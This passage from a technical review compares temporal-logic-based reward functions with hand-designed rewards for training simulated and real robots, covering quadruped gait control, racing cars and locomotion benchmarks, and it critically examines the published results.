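| Commanded speed (m/s) | Hand-designed | Video2STL, Qwen 3.8 | Video2STL, GPT-5.6 | Text2Reward |
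|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 2.63 | 2.63 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.52 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| 1.3 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 1.17 | 0.79 |
| 1.6 | 1.40 | 0.92 | 1.12 | 0.87 |
| 1.9 | 1.40 | 0.98 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 2.1 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.14 |

The Video2STL policies used more than twice as much energy as the hand-designed one at 0.3 m/s, but less from 1.3 m/s upwards. Text2Reward used the least energy at most speeds. The Video2STL policies may have used so much energy at low speed because their formulas require regular steps. With GPT-5.6's formulas, for example, each diagonal pair of feet has to be on the ground together, and in the air together, at least once every 0.58 seconds, even when the robot is barely moving.

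### Where the speed tracking came from

Video2STL's perfect success rate is weaker evidence for logic-derived rewards than it seems, because none of the formulas from the dog video covers speed. The four left after filtering in the GPT-5.6 version cover the two patterns of diagonal steps, the height and pitch of the trunk, and the number of feet on the ground. Atasever and colleagues added separate reward terms for following the commanded forward and turning speeds, with weights of 1.0 and 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the STL score. The robot must have learned to follow commands mainly from these added terms, which are the kind engineers write by hand.

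A third version, with formulas from Gemini 3.1, expressed speed tracking in STL and did much worse. It succeeded in 25% of tests at 0.3 m/s, all tests from 0.5 to 1.3 m/s, 40% at 1.6 m/s and none from 1.9 m/s upwards. Its formula allowed an error of 0.55 m/s at walking speeds, so a robot commanded to walk at 0.3 m/s could satisfy it by standing still. A smaller error still earned more reward, however. This version also had no separate settings for the fastest gait, which may explain its failures at high speed.

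STL rewards can work for speed tracking with better formulas. *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) used handwritten formulas for Barkour that included the commanded speed. The STL policy succeeded in every test up to 2.0 m/s and in 70% at 2.1 m/s, while the policy trained with a hand-designed reward succeeded up to 1.9 m/s and failed every test above that. Both were trained on commands up to 1.9 m/s. As in Video2STL, the STL policy used more energy than the other policy at low speed (2.1 against 1.1 at 0.3 m/s) and less at high speed (1.1 against 1.4 at 1.9 m/s).

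### Choosing the gait

The handwritten formulas were mainly meant to make one policy change its gait with speed. The researchers wanted a walking trot up to 0.7 m/s, a trot up to 1.7 m/s and a bound above that. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together. In a bound, the front legs land together and then the hind legs, and at times all four feet are off the ground.

The formula for bounding requires the robot to spend a minimum share of the time in the air, to land on its front feet and its hind feet at least once in each time window, and to rest only rarely on a diagonal pair. The numerical limits came from 50 recorded runs for each gait, produced by three specialised policies that the researchers had trained on a revised conventional reward.

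Unlike BHNR, which is computed from the steps that follow each step, this reward is computed from the previous 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds, so it is available immediately. A smoothed minimum combines the formulas into scores for safety, speed tracking and gait. The reward is the weighted sum of these three scores, with weights between 1.0 and 1.3, minus a penalty for motor effort.

Atasever and colleagues judged the trained policies' gaits from videos. Only the policy trained on the handwritten formulas used the intended gait at every speed. The policy trained on the hand-designed reward followed the 1.9 m/s command without bounding. That reward had no term for bounding, so the result shows that the formulas can control the gait but doesn't show that a hand-designed reward can't. A fairer comparison would have used a hand-designed reward with terms for leg timing.

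The length of the window affected the gait but had little effect on speed. With windows from 1 to 30 steps, the success rate stayed between 95.6% and 100%, but the intended gaits appeared consistently only with windows of at least 10 steps, or 0.2 seconds. A gait is a pattern over time, so a reward that covers only a step or two can't distinguish a trot from a bound at the same speed. An engineer could also build a memory of earlier states into a hand-designed reward, as Li and colleagues did when they recorded which goals their robot arm had visited.

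No single window length worked well for every change of gait. Changes between walking and trotting nearly always succeeded. With a 10-step window, the robot managed 50% to 90% of changes from a trot to a bound but at most 10% of changes from a bound to a trot. With a 20-step window, it managed at least 85% of changes from a bound to a trot but at most 30% of changes into a bound. The researchers did not test the hand-designed reward this way.

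### Different authors, different formulas

Results also depended heavily on who wrote the formulas. In their paper on specifications from language models, Atasever and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 to write STL formulas for Barkour from a text description. They fitted the numerical limits to recorded expert runs and discarded any formula the experts violated more than half the time. One prompt prescribed the three gaits, and another left the gait open. The table shows the speed up to which each policy succeeded in every test.

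| Reward | Gait left open | Gaits prescribed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 1.9 m/s | not applicable |
| STL, written by the researchers | not tested | 2.1 m/s |
| STL, written by GPT-5.5 | 2.1 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
| STL, written by Qwen 3.6 | 1.3 m/s | 2.1 m/s |
| Text2Reward code | 2.1 m/s | 1.6 m/s |

Switching language models changed the outcome more than switching from the hand-designed reward to the best formulas. GPT-5.5's formulas worked better with the gait left open, and Qwen's worked better with prescribed gaits. With Qwen's formulas and an open gait, every test at 1.6 m/s or above ended early in a fall or another forced stop, as did every test of Text2Reward with prescribed gaits at 1.9 m/s or above. The failure was less serious with GPT-5.5's formulas and prescribed gaits, where the robot stayed upright but missed the commanded speed.

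A robot could follow commands successfully without using a sensible gait. When no gait was prescribed, GPT-5.5's formulas and Text2Reward both led to a bound-like gait at every speed, and the robot bounced visibly at 0.3 m/s. With prescribed gaits, Qwen's formulas produced the wrong gait at every speed up to 1.3 m/s.

The researchers gave the language models' formulas one advantage over the hand-designed reward. For each model, they tried five window lengths and kept the one that worked best in validation, but they used Barkour's reward in its standard form. Qwen's formulas with prescribed gaits succeeded in every test with a 1-step window but in only 27.8% of tests with a 30-step window. With a long window, a single stumble keeps lowering the reward after the robot has recovered.

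Chance in training could explain some of the smaller differences. The policy trained on the researchers' own formulas succeeded in 70% of tests at 2.1 m/s in the July paper and in 100% in the September paper. The researchers don't say in any of the three Barkour papers how many times they trained each policy.

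## Why did the early logic rewards fail on tasks with many requirements?

The TLTL and BHNR rewards both failed on most of eight simulated tasks with five to seven requirements each. Later experiments support two explanations. Robustness depends only on the worst-satisfied requirement, so it does not reflect progress on the others. It also depends on a stretch of the trajectory, while standard algorithms are designed for a reward that depends on the current step. The number of requirements may matter less than it seems, because TLTL did no worse on the tasks with seven requirements than on those with five.

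### Eight tasks, three classes of requirement

Berducci and colleagues tested HPRS, their own logic-derived reward, on five tasks in 2021 and extended the set to eight by 2025. They compared it with TLTL, BHNR and the hand-designed reward that came with each environment.

In the first task, a cart has to carry a pole to a target area, tilting it to pass under an obstacle. A lunar lander has to reach its pad without hitting an obstacle nearby. A two-legged walker crosses flat ground in one task and ground with holes and obstacles in another. A small racing car drives around a walled track, and in a separate task it follows another car. In the last two tasks, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid with 17 joints have to walk to a given position.

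Every task has one target requirement, one to three safety requirements and one to five comfort requirements. The humanoid, for example, must reach its goal (target) and must not fall (safety). For comfort, it should keep up its speed, face the goal, stay upright, limit its effort and keep its joints within their range.

The researchers trained the ant and the humanoid with PPO and everything else with SAC. They trained 10 policies per reward on each task and tested each policy in 50 episodes.

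The ranking score F measured progress during training. It rises to 1.75 for an episode that is safe, reaches the target and is perfectly comfortable. The final tests used simple success rates. The table shows the percentage of episodes that were safe, followed by the percentage that were safe and reached the target.

| Task | Requirements | Time limit (steps) | Hand-designed | TLTL | BHNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
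| Cart-pole | 5 | 400 | 87 / 78 | 31 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Lunar lander | 5 | 600 | 98 / 72 | 92 / 0 | 51 / 49 |
| Walker, flat ground | 6 | 500 | 99 / 99 | 96 / 45 | 21 / 0 |
| Walker, obstacles | 6 | 500 | 84 / 29 | 98 / 0 | 55 / 0 |
| Driving a track | 7 | 300 | 74 / 74 | 38 / 32 | 0 / 0 |
| Following a car | 7 | 300 | 97 / 97 | 94 / 12 | 31 / 0 |
| Ant | 6 | 960 | 96 / 96 | 97 / 0 | 43 / 0 |
| Humanoid | 7 | 960 | 99 / 99 | 99 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

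Policies trained with TLTL never reached the target safely on five of the eight tasks, and those trained with BHNR never did on seven. Policies trained with the hand-designed rewards did so in 29% to 99% of episodes. Each figure comes from 500 episodes, so the zero success rates can't be due to bad luck in testing.

The two logic-derived rewards failed differently. TLTL policies were usually safe but made no progress toward the goal. The humanoid, for example, avoided falling in 99% of episodes but never reached its destination. BHNR policies were mostly unsafe, with a safety rate of 55% at best.

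### How one requirement hides the others

The TLTL formula joins all the requirements with "and", so its robustness is the lowest of their margins. In the invented example below, a walking robot has four requirements, with margins on a scale from −1 to 1. It has learned to walk but makes one violent movement at the start of each episode.

| Margin | Stands still | Walks halfway | Walks almost to the goal |
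|---|---|---|---|
| Stay upright | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Keep up speed | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Limit effort | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Reach the goal | −0.55 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| **Robustness (lowest margin)** | −0.55 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| **Average margin** | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

Walking almost to the goal earns no more than walking halfway, because the effort margin sets the score in both cases. Standing still earns more than either. A robot trained on this score learns to stop moving, much as the TLTL humanoid did.

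Masking had helped the toast-placing arm by directing learning to the neglected gripper, but that arm could satisfy all its requirements at once. On the cart-pole, comfort means keeping the pole balanced, and the cart can't reach its target without tilting the pole, so no trajectory satisfies a formula that requires balance at every moment. Berducci and colleagues intended comfort to hold as often as possible, but joining the requirements with "and" makes comfort as important as avoiding a crash.

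### A score that arrives hundreds of steps late

TLTL gives its reward at the end of the episode. In the benchmark, both algorithms multiplied a reward's value by 0.99 for each step of delay. A reward 300 steps away therefore keeps about 5% of its value, and one 960 steps away keeps about 1/15,500 of it. The robot also gets no indication of which of its 960 actions helped.

Discounting can even reward passivity. A fall ends the episode, so a robustness of −0.5 is discounted to −0.45 if the humanoid falls after 10 steps and to almost nothing if it stays up for 960. Until the robot first finds its goal, it can improve its return just by not falling. This would explain the safe but motionless policies, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

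BHNR gives a reward at every step, yet it did worse than TLTL on most tasks, so earlier feedback alone was not enough. Berducci and colleagues blame masking for the failures of both methods and write that some policies rushed towards the target at the expense of safety.

The rule for ending episodes may have made BHNR's problem worse. If the reward is −0.5 at every step until the robot arrives, the discounted total is about −50 for staying upright for 960 steps and about −5 for falling after 10 steps. Falling early therefore gives a higher total, unless the fall itself brings a large penalty.

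### Why TLTL won in 2017

Li and colleagues had reported that the TLTL reward led to faster learning and better policies than hand-designed rewards. But the hand-designed rewards they tested were weak, as the earlier comparison on robot arms showed, while those in the 2025 benchmark were good. This difference explains why TLTL no longer outperformed hand-designed rewards, but not why its performance fell to zero.

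The number of requirements doesn't explain the failures well either. The 2017 formula for three goals already combined a visiting order, a ban on returning to each goal and three obstacles to avoid. In the 2025 benchmark, TLTL scored zero on both tasks with five requirements but reached the target in 32% of episodes on the track, which has seven. Conflict between requirements, as on the cart-pole, is a more plausible cause.

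Results from a weighted-sum reward support this view. This reward scored the same requirements separately at every step and added the scores with equal weights. Policies trained with it reached the target safely in 90% of episodes on the cart-pole, 91% on the lunar lander and 73% on the ant, but in none on the humanoid. So the long lists of requirements were learnable on at least those three tasks. But the weighted sum removes both masking and delay, so these results don't show which of them caused the failures.

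The learning algorithms also differed. The 2017 arm learned with REPS, which needs only the total score of each episode. SAC and PPO estimate how much reward will follow from the current state, but robustness also depends on what happened earlier. Running REPS on the eight tasks would have separated the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm, but Berducci and colleagues did not do this.

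Finally, they had to reimplement TLTL and BHNR to work with current software. They published their code and acknowledge that the reimplementation makes full reproduction difficult. A team has less reason to tune a rival's method than its own, so better settings might have raised some of the zeros.

Four later methods shed light on these explanations, although none of the teams used the eight-task benchmark.

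### Changing how the margins combine

Singh and Saha (2023), in *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*, attacked masking directly, and they extended the work in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications* (2025). They replaced the minimum in "and" with

A = (ρ₁ + … + ρₙ − δ · erf(μδ)) / n,

where ρ₁ to ρₙ are the margins and δ is the gap between the largest and the smallest. The error function erf rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, and μ controls how quickly it does so. The result is the average margin minus a penalty for unevenness. They call the method SSS, for smoothened summation-subtraction, and apply the same idea to "always" and "eventually".

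With Singh and Saha's setting of μ = 0.3, the robot in the example scores −0.21 for standing still, −0.18 for walking halfway and −0.13 for walking almost to the goal, so getting closer to the goal now earns a higher score. But a positive score no longer guarantees success. Margins of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.1 give a score of 0.37, even though the negative margin means the robot violated a requirement. Singh and Saha argue that a training reward doesn't need this guarantee, and they checked the finished controllers with ordinary robustness.

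They trained six simulated robots with SAC and varied only how the margins were combined. Each formula asked for forward speed, and all but the half-cheetah's also set safety limits. The robots received a reward at every step, based on at most about the previous 20 steps, which largely removed the problem of delay. The table shows how far the robots travelled, in metres.

| Robot | Ordinary robustness | Best of three other variants | SSS |
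|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 307.7 | 471.3 | 541.9 |
| Hopper | 12.1 | 14.0 | 17.3 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 40.0 | 85.0 |
| Walker | 8.6 | −0.1 | 18.7 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 18.4 | 26.8 |

Every robot travelled farthest with SSS. Four robots trained this way met their safety limits in all 100 test episodes, and the swimmer met them in 99. The half-cheetah had no safety limits.

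Masking between requirements can't be the whole reason, because SSS also beat ordinary robustness by a wide margin on the half-cheetah, whose formula has only one condition. Averaging over time must have helped as well. Ordinary robustness scores "eventually" by only the best moment in the window, while SSS rewards speed throughout.

Ordinary robustness also did better here than in the 2025 benchmark. The humanoid moved forward 6.7 metres and stayed within its safety limits in 99 of 100 episodes. Its formula covered only speed and height, with no comfort requirements that could conflict with walking. Moving forward is also an easier task than reaching a particular place.

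The comparison favours SSS in one respect, because Singh and Saha chose its two settings after trials on the hopper, one of the six test robots, but took the settings for two of the other variants from earlier papers. One of those variants was the smooth approximation of the minimum that Li and colleagues used in 2017, when they reported much faster learning. In the new tests, the hopper, the ant and the walker trained with it ended almost where they started. But at the setting used, 20 equal margins produce a score about 3 below their true minimum, so the result is weak evidence about smoothing in general.

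The 100 test episodes also don't show how much luck affected training, and the paper doesn't state how many controllers the researchers trained for each entry. In a separate experiment with the same training length, the half-cheetah covered only 416 metres with SSS, less than it did with the best older variant in the table. That experiment may have used a different formula, since its reported satisfaction margin was far higher.

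Singh and Saha trained all their controllers on logic-based rewards and none on a hand-designed reward for comparison. They used each environment's hand-designed reward to score the finished controllers, and SSS scored highest for all six robots.

### Giving every subgoal a time

*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) addressed late feedback and missing memory. A formula such as "visit A and visit B within 160 steps" doesn't specify the order or timing of the visits. The paper's method, temporal grounded policy optimization, fills in specific times, such as A at step 35 and B at step 120, so the policy can pursue one subgoal after another. PPO trains the policy, and its estimates of future reward guide the search for better times.

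The reward has a term for closeness to the current subgoal, a bonus for each subgoal reached, a bonus for completing the task, and a penalty for broken constraints. At the end, it also includes robustness. The policy also observes the time, its progress through the subgoals, and whether it has broken a constraint.

Meng and colleagues tested which parts mattered by removing some of them in the simplest of their five environments, a point moving in a plane. They used 10 formulas and 7 training seeds.

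| What the policy observes besides its position | Reward | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Time and progress | Robustness at the end | 11.7 |
| Time and progress | Robustness, penalty | 46.9 |
| Time and progress | Robustness, penalty, subgoal bonus | 49.8 |
| Time and progress | Robustness, penalty, closeness | 84.6 |
| Time only | Robustness, penalty, closeness | 47.5 |
| Neither | Robustness, penalty, closeness | 11.4 |
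| Time and progress | All terms | 89.0 |

This is the most direct test of why a TLTL-style reward fails with a step-based algorithm. PPO needed both a suitable memory and feedback at every step. With the memory but robustness given only at the end of an episode, it solved only 12% of the tasks, and with feedback at every step but no memory, it did no better. The extra reward terms arrive earlier and also indicate which subgoal comes next, so the gain isn't purely an effect of timing.

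Another experiment lengthened the point's tasks to as many as 1,000 steps. The success of three older methods that used PPO dropped sharply, while that of the cross-entropy method held steady. The cross-entropy method tries many versions of a policy and keeps those with the highest robustness over a whole episode, so, like REPS, it doesn't have to work out which step earned the reward. This supports the idea that the choice of algorithm helped TLTL in 2017, although a point in a plane is much easier to control than a humanoid.

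In the main comparison, TGPO succeeded in 86.5% of tests on a simulated quadrotor and 61.6% on an ant, where most other methods stayed below 10%. On the moving point, its lead over the next best method was small, at 87.5% to 84.1%. The other methods had ten attempts from each starting position and could count the best, while TGPO had one. The ant could already walk to a nearby point, so TGPO only had to plan its route, and the result isn't comparable with the ant result in the 2025 benchmark. Meng and colleagues compared TGPO only with other methods based on STL, not with a hand-designed reward.

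### Remembering deadlines

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the role of memory in August 2026 with reward machines built from STL formulas. Their five environments included a cart-pole, several robot arms and a dexterous hand. In each, the robot had to move to one side and then the other without going too far. In a harder version, it also had to return to the centre within 30 steps of entering either target region.

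The reward machine starts a clock when such an obligation arises and keeps it in a list that the policy can observe. An unfinished return lowers the reward until the robot is back at the centre, and a missed deadline lowers it permanently.

The researchers compared the reward machines with PPO trained on robustness at every step. To give these policies a memory, they added the last 5, 50 or 500 positions to the observations or used a recurrent neural network, which learns what to remember. They trained each method with five seeds. Policies trained with reward machines soon satisfied the easier formula in nearly every episode, except in one arm environment, and did almost as well on the harder one. The robustness-trained policies got much worse when the deadline was added.

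A list of 500 positions covers a whole episode, so the policies had the information but did not learn to use it. The size of the margins mattered less, since a version of the reward machine that recorded only whether each condition held satisfied the formulas almost as often as the full version, though usually with smaller margins.

The experiment also shows that an extra requirement doesn't always make learning harder. The reward machines did better with the deadline than without it in the arm environment where they had struggled. Bozkurt and colleagues removed the environments' own rewards, so they did not compare the method with hand-designed rewards.

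### Tracing the score back to each action

STL-SVPG, introduced by Zheng and colleagues in September 2026, is the only one of the four methods whose inventors tested it against hand-designed rewards. Like TLTL, it scores the whole task at once, but it differentiates that score through the simulator to identify which actions mattered.

Unlike the arm experiments, their drone experiments compare training on the formula with training on the dense reward, using the same optimiser. In Unlock, the drone must stay in one region for 0.6 seconds, enter a second region within the next two seconds and then return home. Random Cue and Ping-Pong resemble the arm tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the standard deviation over six training seeds.

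| Training method | Unlock | Random Cue | Ping-Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL formula, 64 policies | 87.67 ± 20.23 | 71.93 ± 2.95 | 11.30 ± 4.36 |
| Dense reward, 64 policies | 45.17 ± 32.58 | 66.07 ± 6.29 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| STL formula, 1 policy | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 68.63 ± 9.79 | 4.03 ± 5.00 |
| TD-MPC2, dense reward | 0.02 ± 0.04 | 74.33 ± 17.14 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

With the same optimiser, the formula did better than the dense reward on all three tasks, clearly on Unlock and Ping-Pong. A whole-task robustness score can therefore beat a dense reward if the algorithm can trace the score back to individual actions. The formula was not enough by itself, because a single policy using it never solved Unlock, while 64 policies with the dense reward solved it in 45% of episodes. TD-MPC2 with a dense reward also had the highest average on Random Cue.

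These formulas contain an ordered task and a few safety limits, but no comfort requirements that conflict with the goal, so they test the problem of delay much more than that of masking. The method also needs a differentiable simulator, and contact between objects is hard to simulate accurately. On a real drone, newly trained policies completed Random Cue in 37 of 60 attempts and Ping-Pong in 1 of 60.

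## Does ranking requirements by priority match expert rewards in racing?

On a simulated race track, cars trained with HPRS (hierarchical potential-based reward shaping) completed the lap safely about as often as cars trained with the experts' hand-designed reward, and crashed much less. The ranking probably doesn't explain this, because an ordinary weighted sum of the same requirements did just as well. The ranked reward had a clearer advantage over weighted sums on harder tasks, especially with walking robots.

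### From a ranked list to a reward

HPRS scores every requirement separately at every step, which avoids both the masking and the late feedback of the TLTL reward. Berducci and colleagues compute it in five steps:

1. Sort the requirements. The engineer labels each one "ensure" if it must always hold, "achieve" or "conquer" if it is the goal, and "encourage" if it should hold as often as possible. These labels correspond to safety, target and comfort, ranked in that order. Each task has exactly one target.
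2. Score each requirement between 0 and 1. A safety requirement scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. A target or comfort requirement also scores 1 if it holds, but its score falls gradually to 0 as the violation approaches the worst possible value.
3. Multiply each score by the scores of all higher-ranked requirements.
4. Add up the products. The sum is called the potential, Ψ.
5. At every step, pay the change in the potential, plus a reward of 1 for being at the target.

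The full reward for moving from state s to state s′ is therefore

R′ = R + Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s),

where R is the reward for the target.

Suppose a task has one requirement of each kind, with scores of 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 0.8 for comfort. Safety adds 1 to the potential, the target adds 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and comfort adds 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, for a total of 1.9. If the robot then breaks the safety requirement, all three terms become 0, so the robot loses 1.9 in a single step.

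The racing task has one safety requirement, one target and five comfort requirements. The target score is the share of the lap completed. HPRS adds the comfort scores instead of averaging them, so a car that has safely completed half the lap and fully meets all five comfort requirements has a potential of 1 + 0.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 4, out of a maximum of 7.

The ranking is not strict. If the same car advances to 55% of the lap but its average comfort score drops to 0.8, its potential falls from 4 to 3.75, so it loses reward despite making progress. Under a strict ranking, any progress would outweigh any loss of comfort. *From STL Rulebooks to Rewards* (Aguilar, Berducci and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of the method and calls a strict order too restrictive. That version gave the weighted scores themselves as reward at every step, so a robot could keep earning reward by staying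 in a good position, whereas HPRS rewards only improvement.

Other driving rewards use multiplication without a ranking. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) multiplies factors for speed, lane position, heading and stability, so a value near zero for any one removes almost the whole reward. HPRS multiplies only between ranks, so a jerky car loses its score for smooth control but keeps its score for staying near the centre of the track.

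### What the guarantee covers

Extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. If a robot earned a bonus for approaching its goal and lost nothing for moving away, it could collect the bonus repeatedly by going back and forth. HPRS subtracts the bonus when the robot retreats, so a round trip earns nothing.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that adding the change in a potential function to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the function is. Any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some tasks. Berducci and colleagues repeat the proof for HPRS in episodes without discounting, where the added rewards sum to the final potential minus the initial one.

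The guarantee preserves the best policy for the target reward, which has no crash penalty or comfort term. A crash affects that reward only by ending the episode before the car reaches its target, so a car that crashes earns 0, the same as one that never moves. The theorem therefore preserves the goal of finishing the lap, but it doesn't guarantee a safe or comfortable policy.

The cancellation also leaves the final potential in the total. This value must be the same for every episode if the best policy is to stay the same, and designers normally set it to zero. Berducci and colleagues do not specify the value in their proof. If the final state keeps its ordinary potential, finishing comfortably earns more reward than finishing uncomfortably, and crashing is penalized more than parking. This departs from the theorem, but in a way the engineer would want.

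Training used a discount factor of 0.99, but the HPRS formula does not include one. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s), where γ is the discount factor, as the form that preserves the best policy under discounting. Without γ, an early gain in Ψ counts for more than an equally large loss later.

Three hypothetical trips illustrate the consequence. In the first, the car stays parked at the start. In the second, it drives comfortably at a steady pace, gets halfway round in 100 steps and crashes on the next. In the third, it completes the lap in 200 steps. The calculation uses the ordinary potential for the final state.

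| Trip | Target reward alone, no discount | HPRS, no discount | HPRS, discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes halfway | 0 | −1 | 0.44 |
| Completes the lap | 1 | 7 | 2.73 |

The published formula omits the discount factor γ. With γ at 0.99, crashing halfway therefore earns more than staying parked, as it did in most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined. If the formula included γ, the outcomes would be ranked correctly: the successful car would earn 0.07, the parked car −0.95 over a 300-step episode, and the crashed car −1. The researchers' software may include γ, in which case the problem does not arise. Even without γ, completing the lap earns far more than crashing, so the reward strongly favours finishing if the car can learn to do it.

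*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) later used HPRS in a setting with discounting, but made safety a condition on the policy, separate from the reward. It counts each violation as a cost of 1 and requires the expected discounted cost to stay below a limit chosen by the user. The limit still has to be chosen carefully, because discounting gives late crashes little weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that crashed at step 300 of every episode would have an expected cost of only about 0.05.

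### Seven requirements on a race track

The simulated car is a model of the F1TENTH, a one-tenth-scale racing car. Its controller uses LiDAR, a laser scanner, to measure distances to the walls, and sets the speed and steering angle. The car must never hit a wall (safety) and must complete a lap (target). For comfort, it should stay near the centre of the track, keep above a minimum speed and below a maximum, steer gently and change its commands smoothly. The appendix to the 2021 preprint on HPRS sets the speed limits at 2.0 and 3.5 metres per second.

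These requirements conflict. A car can't get round a tight bend if it always keeps up its speed and never steers sharply, so it has to give up some comfort to finish.

Berducci and colleagues compared HPRS with the hand-designed reward, the equal-weight sum and a second weighted sum that gives safety a weight of 1, the target 0.5 and each comfort requirement 0.25. The cells below show the percentage of episodes that were safe, the percentage that were safe and completed the lap, and a comfort score. The comfort score weights each successful episode by the fraction of time its comfort requirements held.

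| Reward | Racing | Following a car |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 74 / 74 / 0.20 | 97 / 97 / 0.34 |
| HPRS | 97 / 73 / 0.33 | 100 / 99 / 0.46 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 99 / 69 / 0.32 | 74 / 73 / 0.35 |
| Weighted sum, decreasing weights | 96 / 75 / 0.35 | 82 / 81 / 0.37 |

HPRS and the hand-designed reward led to almost the same number of completed laps in racing, but HPRS led to far fewer crashes. With the hand-designed reward, 26% of episodes ended in a crash, and the car finished in all the others. With HPRS, only 3% ended in a crash, while in 24% the car drove safely but ran out of time. For a real car, running out of time is much less harmful than crashing.

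Both weighted sums had the same advantage, with 96% and 99% of episodes safe and similar comfort scores. On this task, scoring the formal requirements separately was enough to produce the advantage, with or without a ranking. The comparison doesn't show that hand-designed rewards are generally less safe, because Berducci and colleagues did not try the expert reward with a larger penalty for crashing.

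The 23-point gap in safety also comes from only 10 policies per reward. If two or three of the policies trained with the hand-designed reward crashed in nearly every episode, they would account for most of the gap. The published table gives averages but not the spread between policies.

### Following another car

In the second driving task, the car has to complete a lap behind a lead car that varies its speed. It must not hit the walls or the lead car. The comfort requirements are a suitable distance to the lead car, gentle steering and smooth commands. None of them covers speed or staying in the centre.

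Here, HPRS clearly did better than the weighted sums. Its cars were safe in 100% of episodes, to the nearest percentage point, while those trained with the weighted sums crashed in 26% and 18%. Cars trained with the expert reward completed 97% of laps safely, almost as many as the 99% with HPRS. That difference means little with 10 policies, so the main gain over the expert reward was in comfort, where HPRS scored 0.46 against 0.34.

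A weighted sum gives a car credit for comfort even when it makes no progress or is about to crash. HPRS withholds most of that credit until the car has covered much of the lap, and all of it after a collision. This difference could explain why the ranking helped in following but not in racing, where the requirements were perhaps easier to satisfy together, though the experiments do not test this.

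### Results on all eight tasks

Results on the other six tasks are more mixed. The table gives the same three figures: safe episodes, safe episodes that reached the target, and the comfort score.

| Task | Hand-designed | HPRS | Equal weights | Decreasing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 87 / 78 / 0.75 | 92 / 87 / 0.84 | 94 / 90 / 0.87 | 88 / 78 / 0.75 |
| Lunar lander | 98 / 72 / 0.72 | 91 / 91 / 0.89 | 91 / 91 / 0.90 | 94 / 91 / 0.91 |
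| Walker, flat ground | 99 / 99 / 0.51 | 96 / 96 / 0.48 | 40 / 40 / 0.19 | 43 / 43 / 0.20 |
| Walker, obstacles | 84 / 29 / 0.17 | 85 / 85 / 0.44 | 7 / 3 / 0.02 | 6 / 3 / 0.02 |
| Ant | 96 / 96 / 0.23 | 90 / 90 / 0.44 | 85 / 73 / 0.44 | 94 / 7 / 0.05 |
| Humanoid | 99 / 99 / 0.23 | 99 / 74 / 0.28 | 88 / 0 / 0.00 | 95 / 0 / 0.00 |

Berducci and colleagues write that HPRS performed as well as the hand-designed reward on all tasks, and often better. Judged only by whether the robot reached its target safely, HPRS was ahead on four of the eight tasks and behind on the other four. Only three of these gaps are larger than 10 points, the most that a single policy failing every episode could lower an average. HPRS led by 56 points on the walker with obstacles and by 19 on the lunar lander, and it trailed by 25 on the humanoid.

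The claim fits the comfort scores better. HPRS scored higher than the hand-designed reward on seven tasks and only 0.03 lower on the flat-ground walker. The researchers also write that HPRS came within 5% of the best reward on every task. That is true of the comfort scores if 5% means 0.05 points, but not of the success rates, where HPRS fell further behind on the humanoid and the ant.

The comfort score lets good comfort make up for missed targets, which reverses the priority that HPRS is meant to express. The humanoid trained with HPRS scored higher than the one trained with the expert reward, although it failed to reach the target in a quarter of its episodes. The researchers' own ranking score F, which gives the target twice the weight of comfort, ranks the expert-reward humanoid higher. The 25-point gap in arrivals lowers the HPRS humanoid's F score by 0.125 relative to the other's.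 Its comfort requirements held about 40% of the time on average, which adds only 0.10, so it would rank lower even if the other humanoid never met a comfort requirement.

Ranking safety first did not always produce the safest policy. On the lunar lander task, policies trained with HPRS broke a safety requirement in 9% of episodes, compared with 2% for policies trained with the expert reward. However, the landers trained with the expert reward often stayed safe without landing on the pad, while every safe lander trained with HPRS reached it.

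The researchers make a more modest claim in the description of their code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *reward_shaping* page, where they call the performance of policies trained with HPRS and with the default rewards "comparable". They add that the default reward was carefully engineered in most of the environments, which suggests that it was not in all of them. The two driving tasks are custom-made, so their default rewards may have been tested less than those of widely used benchmarks like the walker.

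The weighted sums are the better test of what the ranking adds, since they start from the same formal requirements. They matched HPRS on the cart-pole, the lunar lander and the race track but did much worse on both walker tasks and never got the humanoid to its target. They were also sensitive to their weights. On the ant, lowering the weights for the target and comfort reduced the success rate from 73% to 7%. HPRS needed no such weights and worked reasonably well on all eight tasks.

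The ranking may not explain the whole difference. Berducci and colleagues say only that the weighted sums add up a separate reward for each requirement. If those rewards were the scores themselves, a robot could collect them by standing still safely, while HPRS gives no reward for standing still. The comparison would then have changed both the ranking and whether standing still was rewarded. The humanoids fit this explanation, since they stayed safe in 88% and 95% of episodes but never arrived.

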